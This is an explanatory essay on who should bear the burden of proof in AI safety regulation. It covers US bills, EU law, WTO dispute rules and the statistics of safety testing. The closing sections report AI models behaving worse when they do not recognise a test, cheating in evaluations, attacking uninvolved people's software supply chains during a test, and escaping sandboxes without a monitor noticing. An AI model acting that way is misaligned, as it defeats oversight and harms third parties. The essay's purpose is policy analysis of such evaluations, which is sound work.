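Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators in September were considering a different set of rules, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. In an ordinary negligence case, the person who sues must prove that the defendant broke that duty. Unless Congress wrote a different rule, a duty of care would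 give companies a reason to be careful but would not require them to prove anything before releasing a model.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft bill that would put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that would override state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

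In the table below, "open" marks a point that the sponsors' statements and the press accounts leave unsettled.

| Who must show what | To whom | By what standard | At what stage | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act:** the developer, that its model qualifies for approval | The new regulator, with independent verifiers | Open | Before release | Open, but a model without approval stays off the market |
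| **SAFE AI Act draft:** the developer, that its model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Standards still to be set; level of certainty open | Before internal or external deployment | Open |
| **Revised FRONTIER Act:** the developer, that its safety framework is adequate (July version) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standard | Continuing assessments (July version) | Open |
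| **Senate talks:** open; companies would have a duty of care | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| **Anthropic's draft:** the government, that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Level of certainty open | Open | The government loses and cannot block the model |

The last column has the most gaps, although a burden of proof is meant to settle the question in that column. Anthropic's draft has the clearest answer to it, and that answer favours the developer.

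### Laws already on the books

State law requires much less than most of these bills would. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators had put more weight on transparency and less on liability since the fight over SB 1047. It said the Californian, New York and Michigan proposals shared a core requirement that large developers publish documents explaining how they assess risks, reduce them and keep their models secure.

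SB 53 requires a company to disclose its methods, but not to persuade an official that those methods are good enough before it releases a model. If the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the company may still release it. The state has to prove a violation to obtain a penalty.

Those penalties are small for companies of this size. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the caps in three state laws at between $1 million and $3 million. It contrasts them with a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, which would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. Three days of one violation could therefore cost as much as the highest state cap. The draft otherwise resembles the state laws, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could displace them.

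The definition of an incident affects how much evidence regulators would receive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft would count some critical safety incidents even if nobody was harmed. Unlike the state laws, it would leave out cases where a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring. A regulator that later had to prove that a model was dangerous would want reports of both kinds of incident.

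The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is clearer about what happens when a developer's evidence falls short. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the classification stands. The developer can ask for a reassessment later, but only if it has new reasons.

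In this procedure, the developer thus has to prove only that its model belongs in the less regulated group, not that the model is safe. If it fails to prove this, it can still put the model on the market but has extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with harm that has already happened. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned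 in normal use.

A further presumption helps people who face excessive difficulty in proving their case because the technology is so complex. They must still show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. At the WTO, the United States and Canada kept their studies of MGA confidential and still won on that hormone. By contrast, a manufacturer that withheld test results a European court had ordered it to disclose would face a presumption against it.

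## How far does the comparison hold, and can a developer prove safety?

The hormones ruling and the AI proposals assign the burden of proof on different questions. At the WTO, one government tries to show that another has broken a treaty. Under most of the AI proposals, a company tries to show an official that it should be allowed to proceed. A country could therefore require developers at home to prove safety, and a government challenging that requirement at the WTO would still have the burden of proving that it broke a treaty.

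### One model, two burdens

Suppose Brazil passes a law that no company may release a frontier model there until it has shown that the risk of a catastrophe is below a set limit. An American company applies. Its tests are encouraging but don't show that the risk is below the limit, so the regulator turns it down.

The US government can bring a case at the WTO, but the company can't. The panel would decide whether Brazil's law breaks a trade agreement, for instance by restricting trade more than its purpose requires. It would not require the United States to prove that the model is safe or Brazil to prove that it is dangerous.

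| | Before the Brazilian regulator | Before a WTO panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden | The company | The United States |
| What they must show | The risk from this model is below the limit | The law breaks a trade agreement |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The company may not release the model | The law stands |

Both times, the model stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. The hormones dispute had the same two levels. American regulators had approved the hormones based on scientific studies, but the panel thought those studies were irrelevant to whether Europe's ban was lawful.

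So the 1998 ruling does not support the view that a regulator must prove danger before it restricts a product. Nor does it support making companies prove safety, since the Appellate Body was not asked how a government should treat companies. But Brazil could lose a case as Europe did. If the treaty in question required a risk assessment, Brazil would need evidence that frontier models in general could cause the harm its law is meant to prevent, even if the law made companies prove that each model was safe.

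### Which trade agreement would apply?

The SPS Agreement would almost certainly not apply to a law requiring AI developers to prove safety. Its definitions cover pests; diseases carried by animals, plants or their products; and additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food and drink. A law about software falls outside them, even if one of its aims is to stop people using the software to make a pathogen.

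The most likely alternative is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers product rules and the procedures for checking that products comply. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that the European Union notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee in 2021. China objected that the Act defined AI too broadly and gave regulators access to source code. The EU answered that a regulator would have to give reasons for requesting that access. A home regulator would have trouble testing a developer's evidence if trade law prevented it from looking inside the product.

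Notifying a law does not settle whether the agreement covers it. In *EC–Asbestos* and *EC–Sardines*, the Appellate Body held that a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, lay down characteristics of that product, and be mandatory. Brazil's limit on risk might count as a product characteristic. A rule about training might count too, because training determines how the model behaves, and the Appellate Body has accepted that production rules qualify if they are sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics. A rule about whether the company's staff take safety seriously would be harder to bring under the agreement.

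*EC–Sardines* (2002) also shows that the hormones ruling on the burden of proof extends beyond health measures. Europe allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", although a Codex standard let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifying word, such as the country of origin. Peru, which exported another species, complained. The panel made Europe prove that the standard was unsuitable for Europe's purposes. The Appellate Body relied on its reasoning in the hormones case to reverse this, and required Peru to prove that the standard was suitable. Europe still lost, because Peru had enough evidence.

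Brazil would have an easier case under the TBT Agreement than Europe had under the SPS Agreement, because the TBT Agreement does not separately require a measure to be based on a risk assessment. The United States would have to show that the law restricted trade more than necessary, and would probably propose an alternative, such as monitoring models after release and withdrawing dangerous ones. Brazil could reply that withdrawing a model is too late once someone has copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

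The agreement also limits the standard of proof that a country may demand in its approval procedures. Under Article 5.1.2, these procedures may not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that a product meets its rules, taking account of the risk if it doesn't. The United States could accept Brazil's limit and still argue that Brazil demanded too much evidence. That argument would be harder to win the more serious the possible harm.

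But the TBT Agreement covers only goods, and a Brazilian who uses a chatbot on an American server looks more like the buyer of a service. Da Fonseca Azevedo finds that governments have avoided the question. The EU filed its AI Act under information technology, while Kenya filed a code of practice for AI under electrical machinery. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the AI Act under both the TBT Agreement and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

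The choice of agreement could change who has the burden of proof. Under GATS, the United States would first have to show that Brazil had broken an obligation, and many obligations depend on what Brazil has promised for the kind of service involved. If Brazil then argued that its law was necessary to protect human life, it would be invoking an exception and would have to prove that the law met it. The United States had the same burden in 2005, when it defended its restrictions on online gambling as necessary to protect public morals.

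Whichever agreement applied, the WTO's Appellate Body could not hear an appeal, because it has no members. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since 11 December 2019, according to *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026). The United States has blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members at least 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the WTO from adopting the panel's report by appealing. The United States has appealed a report on tax credits in these circumstances, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. Brazil, the EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but only among themselves.

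Panels still draw on the Appellate Body's past rulings. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes how a panel in a dispute between Costa Rica and Mexico over avocados began from the Appellate Body's approach to reviewing health measures. A panel in the Brazilian case would probably start from the hormones and sardines rulings too, but Brazil could keep an unfavourable report from taking effect.

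### Should the burden fall on developers?

Trade law leaves a government free to choose who has the burden of proof at home, so the choice has to be justified on other grounds. Supporters of putting it on developers begin by pointing out that a developer has the training data, the internal test results and the model itself, while outsiders see only what the developer shows them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Keeping testers out can help a developer's case if the government has to prove danger, but it leaves the developer with less evidence if the developer has to prove safety.

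Opponents can answer, as O'Connor did in *Schaffer*, that the law could require disclosure and leave the burden of proof where it is. This answers much of the argument, but it works only if officials know what to ask for. Disclosure also can't supply facts that neither side knows. Developers can't reliably tell by inspecting a model what it will do in a new situation, so even full disclosure may leave the evidence inconclusive. The burden of proof would then decide which side loses.

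Supporters also argue that developers create the risk and profit from it, so they should pay for the evidence. Opponents say this assumes that AI is dangerous, which is the point in dispute, and that the same rule would have held back many useful technologies. One reply is to split the burden, so that critics of AI would first have to show that frontier models as a class could cause serious harm, and only then would each developer have to show that its own model was safe. The first step resembles a prima facie case, made once for a whole technology. This split also addresses the objection that a burden on developers amounts to an indefinite pause, because a developer with good evidence about its own model could go ahead.

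The argument from irreversible harm is stronger, and a little algebra shows how far it goes. Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss if the regulator approves a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit lost if it refuses a safe one. On average, approval costs *qL* and refusal costs (1 − *q*)*B*. Approval is the better choice only if

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If wrongly approving a model is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the regulator should approve any model that is more likely safe than not. If wrongly approving a model is 99 times as bad, it should approve the model only when the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. In that case, the developer should bear the burden of proof and face a demanding standard.

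The strength of this argument depends on how a company releases its model. The company can correct some mistakes by switching off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights anyone can download. It also can't undo some harms, such as a pandemic, however it releases the model.

Opponents reply that refusals can also do permanent harm, since patients may die waiting for a treatment that a refused model would have helped find. Regulators tend to overlook this harm because the people a refused product would have saved are harder to identify than the victims of a bad approval. A strict regime might also hold back careful developers while less careful ones elsewhere go ahead. Supporters answer that a developer can usually apply again with better evidence, so *B* is the harm from a delay, not from losing the model for ever. This answer is good if the delay lasts weeks,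 but weaker if no developer can ever meet the standard.

Opponents say that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a law that required literal proof would in effect ban AI development. This objection holds against literal proof, for much the same reason that the Appellate Body refused to count theoretical uncertainty as a risk. Most supporters ask only for good evidence that a risk is below a limit. Opponents worry that officials would then accept a six-thousand-page file that nobody can assess, or proof of something narrow, such as that a chatbot never uses a particular slur. Independent review reduces that danger, provided that the reviewers can reject a weak argument.

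The burden would also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. If the evidence for one model costs $10 million to produce, it adds 1 per cent to a training budget of $1 billion, but 50 per cent to one of $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt models trained with little computing power, as several of the American proposals do. But an exemption protects small developers only until they try to build a frontier model, when competition with the largest companies would matter most.

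### How much evidence would be enough?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a developer can now offer. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the company's models. Misalignment means that a model has aims its developer did not intend. The company supports this claim with four narrower ones, two of which call such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would also have to decide what probability "very unlikely" means.

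Repeated tests can give a number when failures are easy to define. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is again (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the failure rate, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. For small values of *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is almost the same as −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

A developer that wants to show a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

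If each test takes a computer one minute, 1,000 computers can run three million tests in about two days. If an expert has to spend an hour judging each answer, 1,500 people would need a year to judge them all. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular service, because a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

The same arithmetic shows why the standard matters as much as the burden. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a developer with the burden loses, but so would a government with the burden, because it hasn't seen any failures. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer wins whoever has the burden. A legislature could put the burden on developers, set an easy limit, and get the same result as if it had left the burden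 with the government.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer makes three million prompts by rewording 1,000 questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the developer has in effect run only 1,000 tests. The upper bound is then 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the bound the developer would report.

### When a model recognises a test

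Even three million varied tests provide little evidence about a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from the findings behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

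There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested, though a model may consider that possibility and then do what it would have done anyway. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in a setting designed to tempt it into cheating. When peralice added a sentence saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one setting, so peralice calls it tentative.

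Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports a similar pattern from the testing organisation Apollo Research. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened that awareness. OpenAI also accepts that this awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests.

Developers have published less about how large the effect is. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model and linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much. A regulator needs that information to correct the test scores.

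In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it considers that it may be in a test, and it considers this in 96 per cent of tests but never in real use. Only 4 per cent of the tests can reveal a failure, so three million tests count as 120,000, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 40,000. The developer would need 75 million tests to get back to one in a million. AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a developer with the burden of proof would have to rule it out.

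Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software in their supply chain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes that nothing is real. A failed test can therefore do more to help a government prove danger than a passed test can do to help a developer prove safety.

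A developer might argue instead that its monitoring will catch a model that misbehaves after release. AISI tested this by asking models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits their access, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

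Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Real use would provide evidence that doesn't depend on disguising tests as real requests. A trial in which 10,000 users each made 300 requests would yield three million requests. But the regulator would have to permit the trial before the developer had proved the model safe, and someone would still have to notice the failures.
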